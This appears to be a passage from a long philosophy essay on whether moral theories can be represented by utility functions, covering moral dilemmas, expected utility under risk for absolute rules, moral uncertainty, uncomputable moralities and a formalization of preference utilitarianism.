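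Describing outcomes in more detail does not remove moral dilemmas. Some theories contain absolute prohibitions that can conflict. Suikkanen (2020), in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, borrows an example from Peter Vallentyne in which David has promised his wife and a friend that he will call each of them at exactly five o'clock. He can call his wife, call his friend or call neither. If breaking a promise is always wrong, all three options are wrong.

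Not knowing what to do is a different problem. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) explains that an agent who cannot find out which act is right may have to risk acting wrongly, but this does not mean that every available act is wrong. David already knows all the relevant facts, so more information would not help him.

Vallentyne also distinguishes prohibition dilemmas, in which no option is permissible, from obligation dilemmas, in which the agent must do each of two incompatible things. Brown's R can represent only prohibition dilemmas, because it cannot mark two incompatible options as both required.

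No utility function can forbid all three of David's options, because he has finitely many and at least one must have the highest score. Under the 1/0 function, all three tie. A utility function can forbid every option when there are infinitely many. Suikkanen describes a case of Portmore's in which God promises to make total utility equal to whatever natural number the agent names. Since there is always a larger number, even a utilitarian has to say that whatever the agent names is wrong.

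Dreier dismisses theories with prohibition dilemmas as implausible, and Brown also doubts that dilemmas exist. Brown thinks ruling out dilemmas counts in consequentialism's favour because it gives the theory real content. But the claim that every computable morality has a utility function covers implausible moralities too, so neither reply is enough to defend it. The no-lying theory, for example, is computable and implies some dilemmas.

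Suikkanen instead looks for versions of consequentialism that could produce dilemmas. He finds five, but each has trouble producing dilemmas in the cases where people ordinarily see them.

| Change to consequentialism | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Leave some outcomes unranked, and forbid options that are unranked against each other | If keeping promises and avoiding harm are incomparable, it is a dilemma whether to meet a friend when a demon will give her 20 years of agony if you do |
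| Permit only options with good enough outcomes | If every outcome is below the threshold, it is wrong to let someone's arm break even when the alternative is five billion deaths |
| Permit only options that are best on each of two rankings | If the rankings reflect what is good for different people, buying either of two brands of soap is wrong, because each is better for its own maker |
| Let the ranking depend on which act the agent performs | The best-known version does not make David's promises a dilemma |
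| Count some impossible acts as options | If all impossible acts count, almost everything people do is wrong |

The ranking of outcomes can depend on what the agent does. Suppose an outcome is better when it satisfies more of the preferences of people who actually exist. A couple want a child, but any child they had would strongly prefer not to exist. If they have the child, its preference counts, and not having it would have been better. If they do not, only their own preference counts, and having it would have been better. They act wrongly either way. David's calls do not change who exists or what anyone prefers, so the ranking in his case stays the same whatever he does.

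Defenders of each version can avoid its difficulty by adding the right assumptions. For instance, they could say that promises and harm are incomparable only when the harm falls within a certain range. Suikkanen objects that they would have no reason for choosing that range except that it gives the dilemmas they want. He thinks this could be a defeasible argument against the existence of dilemmas, if two theories with the same verdicts are the same theory and we have no independent grounds for believing in dilemmas. If theories with the same verdicts can still differ, a flaw in the consequentialist copy is not a reason to reject the original theory.

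If the aim is only to find a utility function, unsupported assumptions are not a problem, but some of these changes are. A ranking with gaps, a threshold for good enough outcomes, and a pair of rankings all abandon the rule that right acts are those with the highest number. Counting an impossible act as an option keeps that rule. In *Why Impossible Options Are Better*, Talbot (2020) argues that counting impossible acts is the best way to consequentialize dilemmas and that the alternatives are inadequate.

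We can reproduce all the no-lying theory's verdicts, including its dilemmas, by comparing the available acts with silence even when the agent cannot stay silent. Under the theory's formula, lies always score below silence and honest acts never do. If some honest act is available, it scores at least as much as silence, so the best honest act is still right. If every available act is a lie, they all score below silence, so they are all wrong and the agent faces a dilemma.

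The method depends on adding silence to the agent's options and leaving out other impossible acts. If the agent also had to consider an impossible truth that would save a million people, telling an ordinary truth that saves one person would be wrong. Suikkanen considers the suggestion that impossible acts should count only when it is the agent's fault that they are impossible. That might explain why David should have been able to call both people, since he made both promises, but it cannot explain a case like Sophie's, in which someone else forces her to choose which of her children will die.

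Talbot also thinks work on these questions has focused too much on whether acts are wrong or permissible, and too little on how wrong they are and what people should do if they are going to act wrongly anyway. The formula for the no-lying theory could help with both, because it ranks lies by how many people they save. Someone who thinks the number of lives saved affects how wrong a lie is can treat the lie that saves the most people as the least wrong, while still holding that the agent should not tell it.

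## Whether absolute rules can be given an expected utility

Agents often don't know which outcome an act will have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that consequentialists may then have to evaluate an act's prospect, meaning its possible outcomes and their probabilities. A ranking of outcomes does not determine a ranking of prospects. The no-lying theory, for example, ranks honestly saving five people above honestly saving one, and ranks every lie below both. Suppose a speaker can save one person by telling the plain truth, or five by telling a half-truth that the speaker thinks has a 10% chance of counting as a lie. The theory's ranking of outcomes does not determine whether to tell the plain truth or the half-truth.

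Expected utility would settle the matter, but only if the sizes of the utilities are meaningful. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the ordinalists, who wanted to stop treating utility as a numerical magnitude, seriously threatened the idea of maximising an average of utilities. In 1926 Frank Ramsey pointed out that an agent's choices under uncertainty reveal more than how the agent ranks outcomes. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

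### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Let P, Q and R be gambles. Write P ≺ Q if Q is better than P, and P ⪯ Q if Q is at least as good. The gamble αP + (1 − α)R gives P with probability α and R otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, in a standard form, are:

- Ordering: any two gambles are comparable, and if P ⪯ Q and Q ⪯ R, then P ⪯ R.
- Independence: for any α strictly between 0 and 1, P ⪯ Q if and only if αP + (1 − α)R ⪯ αQ + (1 − α)R. Adding the same chance of R to both sides makes no difference.
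- Continuity: if P ≺ Q ≺ R, there are probabilities α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αP + (1 − α)R ≺ Q ≺ βP + (1 − β)R. A large enough chance of P makes the gamble worse than Q, and a small enough chance makes it better.

For gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, the theorem states that a ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if some utility function *u* on outcomes gives

P ⪯ Q if and only if E_P[*u*] ≤ E_Q[*u*],

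where E_P[*u*] is the expected utility of P. Any other utility function that works has the form *au* + *b*, with *a* greater than 0, so only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) verifies the theorem formally in Lean 4, a programming language for checking proofs.

The standard proof finds the numbers by comparing gambles. Suppose silence gets 0 and a truth that saves one person gets 1. To score a lie, we look for a gamble between the truth and the lie that is exactly as good as silence. If the truth has probability α in that gamble, then

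α × 1 + (1 − α) × *u*(lie) = 0, so *u*(lie) = −α/(1 − α).

Suppose silence scores 0, and a gamble leads either to a lie or to an outcome that scores 1. The lie's score depends on the chance of lying at which the gamble is exactly as good as silence. The lie scores −99 if that chance is 1%, and −999,999 if it is one in a million. If silence is better than the gamble however small the chance of lying, the two are never equal, and this method can't give the lie a score.

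### A computable version

The classical theorem guarantees that a utility function exists, but not that a program can calculate it. Josiah Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann Morgenstern Representation Theorem* gives conditions under which a program can. It allows infinitely many outcomes, such as all the real numbers, and gambles with any probability distribution over them. A program cannot read an arbitrary gamble of this kind, so the theorem relies on simple gambles, which have finitely many outcomes from a fixed list and probabilities that are fractions. These can approximate any other gamble as closely as we like.

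A preference relation is "computable continuous" if it meets two conditions. First, a gamble that is better or worse than another must remain so after any small enough change. Second, there must be one program that, given any simple gamble, lists everything better than it, and another that lists everything worse. The programs list regions of gambles because there are too many gambles to list individually. A gamble exactly as good as the given one never appears on either list. The programs don't have to detect such ties, whereas the numbering method for sure options needed a program that could.

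Lopez-Wild proves that if a complete and transitive preference relation is computable continuous and satisfies the other axioms, it has a computable utility function, meaning that a program can approximate each utility to any required precision. For instance, the program can test whether a gamble's utility exceeds 0.7 by comparing the gamble with a 70% chance of an option with utility 1 and a 30% chance of an option with utility 0. Repeating the comparison with other probabilities narrows down the utility. The function is unique in the same way as before, except that if two such functions are both computable, *a* and *b* must be computable too.

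The converse has only a partial proof. If a utility function is computable and continuous, ranking gambles by its expected value gives a computable continuous preference relation, provided the outcomes form a "computably compact" space. This means that whenever a program lists regions that together cover the whole space, another program can find a point in the list by which they have already covered it. The numbers from 0 to 1 form such a space, but the whole number line does not. Lopez-Wild uses this condition to calculate a limit on the size of the utilities, and leaves open whether the result holds without it. (The preprint's continuity axiom uses ⪯ throughout. In that form, even an expected-utility maximiser violates it when P and Q tie and R is better.)

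PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists the paper as a 2025 article in the journal *Synthese*. Economists had already worked on the topic, including Richter and Wong in *Computable preference and utility* (2000).

For choices under risk, the theorem is the closest counterpart to the claim that every computable morality has a utility function. But it assumes independence and continuity, and a computable morality can violate both.

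### What lexical priority does

Lexical priority can prevent a theory from having even an ordinal utility function. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard example in 1954. Suppose a theory ranks outcomes by how little pain they contain and uses pleasure only to break ties. If both quantities vary continuously, a pair of real numbers (*x*, *y*) can describe each outcome, where *x* measures freedom from pain and *y* measures pleasure. One pair is better than another if its *x* is higher, or if the *x*s are equal and its *y* is higher.

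If this ranking had a utility function *u*, then *u*(*x*, 1) would be greater than *u*(*x*, 0) for every real number *x*, leaving a gap between the two. The gaps for different values of *x* could not overlap, because every outcome with a higher *x* must score above every outcome with a lower one. Each gap would contain a fraction, so there would be a different fraction for every real number. But there are only countably many fractions and uncountably many real numbers, so *u* cannot exist.

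The problem disappears if *x* and *y* are always fractions, since a program can list all such pairs and assign them numbers that preserve their ranking. But expected utility still fails. Suppose we extend the no-lying theory to uncertain choices with a rule that minimises the chance of lying and uses the expected number of people saved only to break ties. A program can apply this rule to any simple gamble, and the rule satisfies the ordering and independence axioms. But it violates continuity, because silence is better than any gamble between the truth and a lie, however unlikely the lie is. So no real-valued expected utility represents the extended theory, even though it is computable and finitely expressible.

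An absolute rule has an ordinal utility function if we treat each gamble as an option and assign a number to the gamble itself. This supports the weaker claim that some ordering reproduces the rule's verdicts, but the numbers are no longer averages of the utilities of outcomes.

### Every finite penalty permits some risk

Suppose we give up on forbidding every risk and use ordinary numbers instead. An honest act scores the number of people it saves, and a lie scores −L. The half-truth saves five people if it is honest, and has a probability *p* of being a lie. It has a higher expected utility than a truth that surely saves one person if

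5(1 − *p*) − L*p* > 1, or *p* < 4/(5 + L).

| Penalty L | The half-truth wins if the chance of lying is below |
|---|---|
| 15 | 20% |
| 95 | 4% |
| 995 | 0.4% |
| 999,995 | 0.0004% |

The limit stays above zero for any finite L. The formula that represented the no-lying theory under certainty assigns a score of only −1/6 to a lie that saves five people, so it would favour the half-truth at any risk below about 77%.

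The limit also rises with the number of people at stake. Suppose the penalty is 995 and a statement is 99% likely to be a lie, but would save 100,000 people if honest. Its expected utility is 0.01 × 100,000 − 0.99 × 995, or about 15, which is higher than that of the plain truth. So a finite penalty that looks severe in everyday cases can permit an almost certain lie in an emergency.

Defenders of an absolute rule could reply that their rule forbids lying, not risking a lie. But they would then have to explain what an agent should do when unsure whether an act would break the rule. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, lists three answers that philosophers generally reject. The first permits an act only if the agent is certain it won't break the rule, which forbids almost everything. The second permits an act if there is any chance it complies, which forbids almost nothing. The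 third permits an act if it does not in fact break the rule, but ordinary people cannot use that standard to make decisions.

### Infinite penalties

In 2010 Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele proposed a model in which the outcome of an absolutely prohibited act has a utility of −∞, and that of an absolutely obligatory act +∞. As Tarsney explains, they used the infinities only to represent the priority of duties over other reasons, since a Kantian's reason for not lying isn't that lies are infinitely bad.

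Infinite utilities represent absolute rules badly under uncertainty. If a lie has utility −∞, a half-truth that might count as a lie has expected utility −∞ whether the chance is 10% or one in a billion, the same as a certain lie. An agent who cannot eliminate the risk of lying therefore has no reason to reduce it. Tarsney calls this "Pascalian paralysis" and adds that it gets worse if every option has some chance of fulfilling a duty, with utility +∞, and some chance of violating one. Expected utility is then the sum of +∞ and −∞, which is undefined. Tarsney finds it implausible and ad hoc to avoid this by insisting that rational agents never assign positive probability to infinitely good or bad outcomes.

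Hyperreal numbers handle the risks better. If the penalty for lying is a hyperreal number ω, larger than every ordinary number, a 10% risk has an expected penalty of ω/10 and a 1% risk has one of ω/100, so the smaller risk is better. We can get the same ranking by giving each act a pair of numbers, or vector. The first entry is the negative of the probability of lying, and the second is the expected number of people saved honestly. The plain truth gets (0, 1) and the half-truth gets (−0.1, 4.5). The agent compares the first entries, and compares the second only if the first are equal.

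This reproduces the extended theory exactly. Whether it gives the theory a utility function depends on whether a utility has to be a real number. But the theory is hard to accept. If one statement has a one-in-a-million chance of being a lie and would save one person, while another has a two-in-a-million chance and would save a thousand, the agent must choose the first. Two acts seldom carry exactly the same risk of lying, so the instruction to help as many people as possible would almost never affect the choice.

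### Thresholds

Most of the recent debate about absolute rules and risk is about threshold views, on which an agent may risk breaking a rule as long as the probability stays below some limit. Critics find any particular limit arbitrary. It would be odd, for example, if a 27% chance of breaking a promise didn't count against going to a football match at all, while a 28% chance ruled it out.

Smith and Jackson (2006) raised a more technical objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop a skier only by shooting him. Your moral theory requires you to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others, but absolutely forbids killing anyone who threatens people innocently. You don't know whether either skier realises what he is doing. Suppose the limit on the risk of killing an innocent person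 is 10%, and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. Then you should shoot the first skier, and you should shoot the second. But if you shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so it seems that you should not shoot both.

Several philosophers have defended limits of this kind, and Yoaav Isaacs suggested a similar rule, that an agent may take a morally risky option only if they know that it isn't of a forbidden type. In response to the skier case, Tarsney argues that absolute rules apply separately to each choice. They forbid telling one lie now to avoid five later, so an agent should not add up risks across choices either. On this view, shooting both skiers is permissible because shooting each of them is, even if a good marksman could do it with one bullet. But if the only way to stop either skier is to hit both with a single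 bullet, firing it is one choice with a 17% risk, so it is wrong. Whether an agent may fire that bullet therefore depends on whether they could have shot the skiers separately, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive.

A threshold view also violates the independence axiom. Suppose the view forbids any choice with more than a 10% chance of resulting in a lie, and ranks a half-truth with an 8% chance of being a lie above the plain truth because the half-truth would save more people. Now suppose there are two gambles, each using a coin toss to choose between one of these statements and a remark that has a 14% chance of being a lie. The gamble with the half-truth is forbidden because it has an 11% chance of ending in a lie, while the gamble with the plain truth is permitted because its chance is 7%. The order has reversed even though both options were combined with the same remark at the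 same probability, which the axiom rules out. So a utility function that assigns numbers only to lies and people saved cannot represent a threshold view by its expected value, even with hyperreal numbers.

### A threshold from stochastic dominance

Tarsney uses a principle called stochastic dominance to try to show that a limit need not be arbitrary. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. For example, suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second dominates the first, because both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, and only the second can pay $2. Choosing a dominated option seems hard to justify.

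In the main example, you have tickets to a match but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. Keeping a promise is worth +∞ and breaking one is worth −∞. If you made no promise, the match is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. The table gives the probability that each option reaches each level if there is a 50% chance that you promised.

| Option | At least −∞ | At least 5 | At least 20 | +∞ |
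|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the house | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to the match | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting dominates as long as the chance that you promised is at least 50%. At 49%, the match has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 49% chance, so neither option dominates. The limit falls to 40% if there is also a one-in-three chance that your team will lose and you will have a miserable afternoon.

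A limit of 50% is lenient for serious wrongs, and it is the same for a white lie as for a killing. Tarsney agrees that a judge should not ignore a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent, and offers dominance as a minimum requirement that deontologists can supplement. A rule that accounted for both the probability and the seriousness of a wrong would come close to maximising expected value.

The result also depends on giving infinite value to keeping the promise, and the no-lying theory gives honesty no such reward. If the plain truth is worth 1 and a lie is worth −∞, a half-truth that might save five people has a better chance of reaching 5, even if it is 99% likely to be a lie. The plain truth therefore dominates the half-truth only if the half-truth is certain to be a lie. If we give every honest act +∞, the plain truth dominates at any risk above zero, but telling the truth then ties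 with silence, although the theory prefers the truth. Tarsney notes that enough background uncertainty about the value of all the options can make an infinite reward unnecessary and push the limit close to zero. The limit then depends on how uncertain the agent is about other things.

### Making the risk part of the outcome

A commenter on *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* suggests applying the infinite penalty to any act that the agent now believes is too likely to be a lie, rather than to lies themselves. An agent may not know whether a half-truth is a lie, but it can know that its own estimate of the probability is above the limit. The penalty then never has to be multiplied by a small probability.

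This works even with a finite penalty. Let an outcome score −1 if it includes taking more than a 10% risk of lying. Otherwise, it scores the number of people saved honestly. Every act above the limit then has an expected utility of −1, and every act within it has at least 0. At a 10% risk, the half-truth has an expected utility of 4.5, which beats the plain truth's 1. At an 11% risk, it has −1. Maximising expected utility therefore gives the threshold view's verdicts whenever some available act is within the limit. The violation of independence disappears because outcomes now include the risk the agent took.

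However, the numbers no longer mean much. The axioms require a ranking of every gamble, including a coin toss between an outcome in which the agent exceeded the limit and one in which the agent did not. If agents always know the risks they take, no act offers this gamble, so no real choice can determine whether exceeding the limit should score −1 or −1,000.

The commenter also doubts that agents can define their acts and methods of reasoning precisely enough to be certain of obeying the rule. If an agent may have misjudged whether a risk was above the limit, an infinite penalty again dominates every choice, and a finite one again permits some risk of breaking the rule.

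The same commenter worried that an absolute rule needs a new utility function at each moment. One reply was to use a single function that gives −∞ to every history containing a lie. But unless the agent is certain of never lying, every option carries some chance of a lie during the rest of the agent's life, so every option has an expected utility of −∞. The function's defender also acknowledges that someone might tamper with the agent's mind, and the function would then need a definition of "I" to determine whether a later lie is the agent's own. An absolute rule under uncertainty therefore needs a function that takes the moment of choice as an input.

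### Utilities without an upper limit

Even a theory with no absolute rules can fail to give an act a finite expected utility if there is no limit on how good an outcome can be. Suppose an honest act has a 1/2 chance of saving two people, a 1/4 chance of saving four, a 1/8 chance of saving eight, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected number of people saved, so the total is infinite. A second act that saves one extra person in every case is clearly better, but its expected utility is also infinite.

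De Blanc shows that this problem can arise without anyone designing a strange gamble. The agent in the proof gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about its environment, and a program can calculate a lower bound for each probability. The probabilities shrink as the hypotheses become more complicated, but short programs can output extremely large numbers, and the largest output among the first *n* programs repeatedly exceeds any computable function of *n*. If a program can find environments with utility above any given limit, then infinitely many environments have a utility that, multiplied by their probability, is at least 1. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined.

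The proof assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc calls perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper. This assumption fits most moral theories poorly, because they also count people saved out of the agent's sight. The repeated doubling above does not depend on this assumption.

Bounding the utilities solves the problem. For example, we could give an honest act that saves *n* people a utility of *n*/(*n* + 1), which never reaches 1. With a penalty L for lying, an act could then beat saving one person for certain only if its chance of being a lie were below 1/(2 + 2L), no matter how many people it might save. With a penalty of 49, that limit is 1%. But saving nine people for certain would have a utility of 0.9, so it would rank above a 90% chance of saving everyone on Earth. Lopez-Wild's theorem also requires bounded utilities.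 Without a bound, gambles with ever smaller chances of saving ever more people could become more valuable while approaching the certainty of saving nobody, which would violate his continuity condition.

### Decision theory for non-consequentialists

The general representation result in Oddie and Milne's *Act and value* (1991) depends on the assumptions about value and risk that Peterson expected many non-consequentialists to reject. If values are real numbers, no expected utility can reproduce the verdicts of theories that forbid every risk of lying, so any general representation result has to exclude or reinterpret those theories.

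Others use these representations as practical tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this pragmatic consequentializing and attributes it to Colyvan, Cox and Steele, and to Seth Lazar. Lazar starts with his deontological theory's verdicts when the agent knows all the facts. He constructs a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts, then applies decision theory to work out what the theory implies when the agent is uncertain about the facts. He writes that this "makes deontological decision theory possible".

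The verdicts alone don't determine how large the penalty for lying should be. Penalties of 15 and 95 give the same verdicts whenever the agent knows which acts are lies. But if the half-truth has a 10% risk of being a lie, it scores 3 with the first penalty and −5 with the second, while the plain truth scores 1 either way. Someone has to judge how serious a lie is compared with a death before decision theory can rank the two options. Deontologists who believe that wrongs come in degrees may be willing to make that judgement. Tarsney argues that assigning finite values gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology and sacrifices simplicity to fit doubtful intuitions. In a 2008 reply to Smith and Jackson, Ron Aboodi and colleagues claimed that hardly any secular deontologists today are absolutists, although Michael Huemer has listed several apparent exceptions.

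### Uncertainty about which theory is right

People can also know all the facts and still be unsure what morality requires. In one of Tarsney's examples, someone agreed by text message to help paint a house while under the influence of a strong painkiller, and now wonders whether the promise is binding. One popular approach treats moral theories like possible states of the world. If an agent gives probability P(T) to each theory T, and *c*_T(A) is how choiceworthy act A is according to that theory, the expected choiceworthiness of A is

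EC(A) = Σ P(T) × *c*_T(A).

A commenter on *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* suggests that restating every theory in consequentialist terms might make this easier. But having a utility function for each theory isn't enough. Suppose someone gives 90% probability to a theory that counts only lives, and 10% to the no-lying theory. They can tell a lie that saves five people or a truth that saves one. The table uses functions A and B from the first example, which both represent the no-lying theory under certainty.

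| Function for the no-lying theory | Expected choiceworthiness of the lie | Expected choiceworthiness of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| A (lie 0, truth 2) | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| B (lie −3, truth 100) | 4.2 | 10.9 |

The agent should lie according to the first row and tell the truth according to the second. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would not settle which row to use even if both theories satisfied its axioms, because it leaves the unit of each theory's utility function arbitrary. Multiplying all the no-lying theory's utilities by 100 would give that theory 100 times as much influence. The agent therefore needs a way to compare amounts of value between theories. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) has one chapter on such comparisons and another on theories that supply only an order. Infinite penalties raise the problem of fanaticism. If one theory assigns a lie a utility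 of −∞, even a one-in-a-million chance that the theory is true outweighs any finite value that other theories assign to the lie.

Methods that avoid comparing theories have problems of their own. The simplest is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this can lead to a series of choices that is worse in expected moral value according to every theory the agent takes seriously. Suppose an agent favours one theory on Monday and another on Tuesday, and each day makes a choice that gains 1 unit according to the favoured theory and loses 10 according to the other. By Tuesday night, the agent has lost 9 units according to both. Gustafsson finds the same problem in several other methods that avoid comparisons, including some that rescale each theory's values to a common range or spread.

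## Whether an uncomputable moral system can be used by anyone

The argument for leaving uncomputable moral systems out of ethics is that nobody could use them. It has three premises:

1. To use a moral system, an agent must reach its verdicts by some procedure.
2. Every procedure an agent can follow is computable.
3. No computable procedure yields all the verdicts of an uncomputable system.

The conclusion is that even if someone held an uncomputable morality, other agents could not adopt it, check whether anyone complied with it, or use it to coordinate. The third premise is true by definition, but it is about all of a system's verdicts. The first premise does not specify how many verdicts an agent has to reach, and the conclusion follows only if the agent has to reach all of them.

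### What agents can find out under the halting morality

The halting morality permits act *n* if and only if program *n* halts, and it always permits doing nothing. An agent can investigate an act by running its program. If the act is permitted, the program will eventually halt and the agent will know, but if the act is forbidden, the program will run forever and the agent will never find out this way. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, call the halting problem semi-decidable for this reason.

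An agent can prove that some acts are forbidden without running their programs. If the only instruction in program 12 is to repeat itself, program 12 never halts, so act 12 is forbidden. But no reliable method can identify every forbidden act, no matter how long anyone applies it. If one could, an agent could apply it to any program while also running that program, and eventually either the program would halt or the method would show that it never will. That would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

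This makes the morality hard to enforce. A court might have to try someone for act 500 when program 500 has been running for ten years. If courts convict only on proof, they will never convict some wrongdoers. If they convict whenever a program has run for ten years, they will convict some people whose programs would have halted in the eleventh. Under the opposite rule, which permits act *n* if and only if program *n* never halts, every wrong act can eventually be proved wrong, but some innocent people can never be proved innocent.

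Even so, anyone can obey the halting morality. Doing nothing is always permitted, and so is any act whose program has already halted. Someone who chooses only from these options will pass up many permitted acts but never do wrong. To act rightly, an agent needs only a procedure for finding one permitted option each time it chooses, which is less than the argument assumes.

Some moralities rule out even that. Consider a series of choices between going left and going right, with this rule for choice *n*:

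- If program *n* halts after an even number of steps, the agent must go left.
- If it halts after an odd number of steps, the agent must go right.
- If it never halts, the agent may go either way.

Suppose a program C always named a permitted direction. A programmer could then write a program D that computes its own number and runs C to get the direction for that choice. (By a standard result, programs can refer to their own text.) D then halts after an even number of steps if C answers "right", and after an odd number if C answers "left". Either way, C is wrong about D, so C cannot exist. An agent who tossed a coin each time might, by luck, comply in every choice.

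### Tables, measurements and guesses

A lookup table can hold the verdicts on any finite set of choices, so the third premise doesn't rule out computing the verdicts people need in a lifetime, though obtaining the table would be difficult.

Under the halting morality, an agent could judge the first million acts if it knew only how many of the first million programs halt. It could run all of them side by side until that many had halted, and conclude that the rest never will. The number has at most seven digits, but no general method can find such numbers, because such a method would solve the halting problem. If the number were too high, the agent would wait forever for another program to halt.

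The second premise may also be false if agents can get answers from the world instead of calculating them. A participant in *Does the Utility Function Halt?* imagines a universe in which the digits of the fine structure constant, which physicists measure, encode the solution to the halting problem. Agents there could look up verdicts that no program could calculate. However, a measurement gives only finitely many digits, so at any time the agents would have only finitely many answers. They would also have no general way to confirm the answers for programs that never halt.

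Another option is to guess. The same discussion mentions an agent that wants to sort rocks into piles whose sizes correspond to programs that never halt. In practice, the agent will choose sizes that correspond to programs it thinks never halt, because it has a proof or because the programs pass some rough test. Someone who tried to follow the halting morality would also have to rely on proofs or rough tests.

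But a substitute can converge on the original. Suppose someone starts by treating every act except doing nothing as forbidden, keeps all the programs running, and permits an act once its program halts. They will change their mind about each act at most once and will eventually be permanently right about it, although they may never know that they are. Two people who use this method will eventually agree about each act, though they may disagree in the meantime if one has been running the programs for longer. It seems reasonable to say that both are using the halting morality. Someone who permits an act only if its program halts within a year is following a different, computable morality, and has no reason to reconsider when a program halts in the second year.

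Some uncomputable moralities do not allow this. For example, if a morality permits act *n* exactly when program *n* halts on every input, no method of revising guesses will settle on the right verdict for every act.

### Standards that nobody can apply

A criterion of rightness might be true even if nobody could apply it, though many philosophers reject this possibility. *Making Morality Work* (Graham 2019), a review of Holly Smith's book of the same name, describes the "Usability Demand", which says that an acceptable moral theory must be usable. The demand rests on the idea that ethics is inherently practical, so a theory that fails to give agents adequate guidance in their circumstances must be false. If the demand is right, the argument that uncomputable moralities are unusable would also show that they are false.

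The demand is a problem for many computable theories too. Another review, *Holly M. Smith, Making Morality Work*, explains that Smith is concerned with how people's cognitive limitations prevent theories from guiding them, which creates the problems of error and uncertainty. A doctor who must do what is best for a patient but doesn't know which of two drugs will work has this difficulty, even though no uncomputable function is involved.

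According to Oxford University Press's description of *Making Morality Work*, Smith considers three responses and defends a version of the third, in which a moral theory has two tiers. The top tier contains an account of what makes acts right, and the lower tier contains decision guides people can use. The halting morality could have this structure, with "do only those acts whose programs have halted" as one of the guides.

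An uncomputable top tier would still matter in practice because it determines which guides are better. For example, one guide might reject an act if its program hasn't halted after one year, while a second waits two years. The second accepts every permitted act that the first accepts, and we can know this without knowing which programs halt. A practical ethics may therefore lose something by ignoring uncomputable standards.

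Clarke-Doane (2021), in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, argues, against Smith, that no moral theory is universally usable in the sense most relevant to action. Even an agent who knew all the normative facts would still have to decide what to do. For example, someone whose program outputs "forbidden" for an act can still ask whether to do it. If a usable theory has to settle that question, computable theories are no more usable than uncomputable ones. The argument about use therefore needs a weaker sense of "usable", in which a theory only has to provide its verdicts.

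Coordination needs rules that are both short and quick to apply, and a computable morality may be neither. In the mailing-list post *ethics vs intelligence*, Sandberg (2012) notes that agents often get better outcomes by coordinating their policies, which gives them a reason to state those policies succinctly. Short formulations are also quicker for each person to apply. The halting morality takes one sentence to state, so people could agree on it in a minute, but they could not always tell whether their neighbours were keeping to it. If a computable morality consisted of a table with a trillion rows, people could look up any verdict but would struggle to tell one another what they had agreed to.

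### Computable utilities without computable choices

The left-or-right rule has a utility function that a program can calculate to any required precision. Going left always scores 0. Going right in choice *n* scores

- 1/2^*k* if program *n* halts after *k* steps and *k* is odd
- −1/2^*k* if it halts after *k* steps and *k* is even
- 0 if it never halts.

In every choice, the rule permits exactly the options with the highest score. A program can estimate the score for going right, with an error of less than a thousandth, by running program *n* for ten steps. If program *n* halts by then, the score is known exactly. Otherwise, the score lies between −1/2,048 and 1/2,048, so 0 is close enough. Running more steps gives a more precise answer.

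Yet no program can always choose an option with the highest score, because such a program would do what C was supposed to do. The problem comes from ties, since a program that could test whether any two such scores are equal could determine whether going right scores exactly 0, and therefore whether program *n* halts.

The numbering method for ranked options avoids this because its program writes out every score as a fraction. The scores for the left-or-right rule are fractions too, but no program can always identify them. The problem also remains for the utilities in Lopez-Wild's theorem about gambles, which a program can only approximate.

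A program can always find an option that is nearly the best. To get within 0.01 of the highest score, it can estimate every score to within 0.005 and choose the option with the highest estimate. If the scores measure something like lives saved, an expected loss of a hundredth of a life may be tolerable. But if only the order of the scores matters, a tiny gap can separate a permitted act from a serious wrong. In the formula for the no-lying theory, silence scores 0 and a lie that saves a million people scores about −0.000001. An agent that accepts any option within 0.01 of the best could tell that lie when it ought to stay silent.

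### A formula for preference utilitarianism

Nobody believes in the halting morality or the left-or-right rule. A more realistic example comes from preference utilitarianism, which says that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* (Oesterheld, 2015) tries to state this view precisely enough to apply to a purely physical world.

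His model world is a cellular automaton, in which each cell has one of a finite number of states and a fixed rule updates them all at every step. The rule doesn't mention agents or preferences, so the formula has to find them. Oesterheld treats every finite pattern of cells as a possible agent, and every utility function over histories of the world as a hypothesis about what that pattern wants. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that pattern *s* has utility function *u* as its goal is

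P(*u* | *s*) = P(*s* | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(*s*).

P(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational agent trying to maximise *u* would have chosen *s*. P(*u*) is the plausibility of *u* as a goal before anyone considers the pattern. A meaningless pattern should get a high probability only for functions that value all histories equally, so its supposed preferences would make no difference to any choice. The total value of a history *h* is

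Σ_i Σ_s Σ_u P(*u* | *s*) × *u*(*h*),

where the sums cover all time steps, all the patterns that exist at each step, and all possible utility functions.

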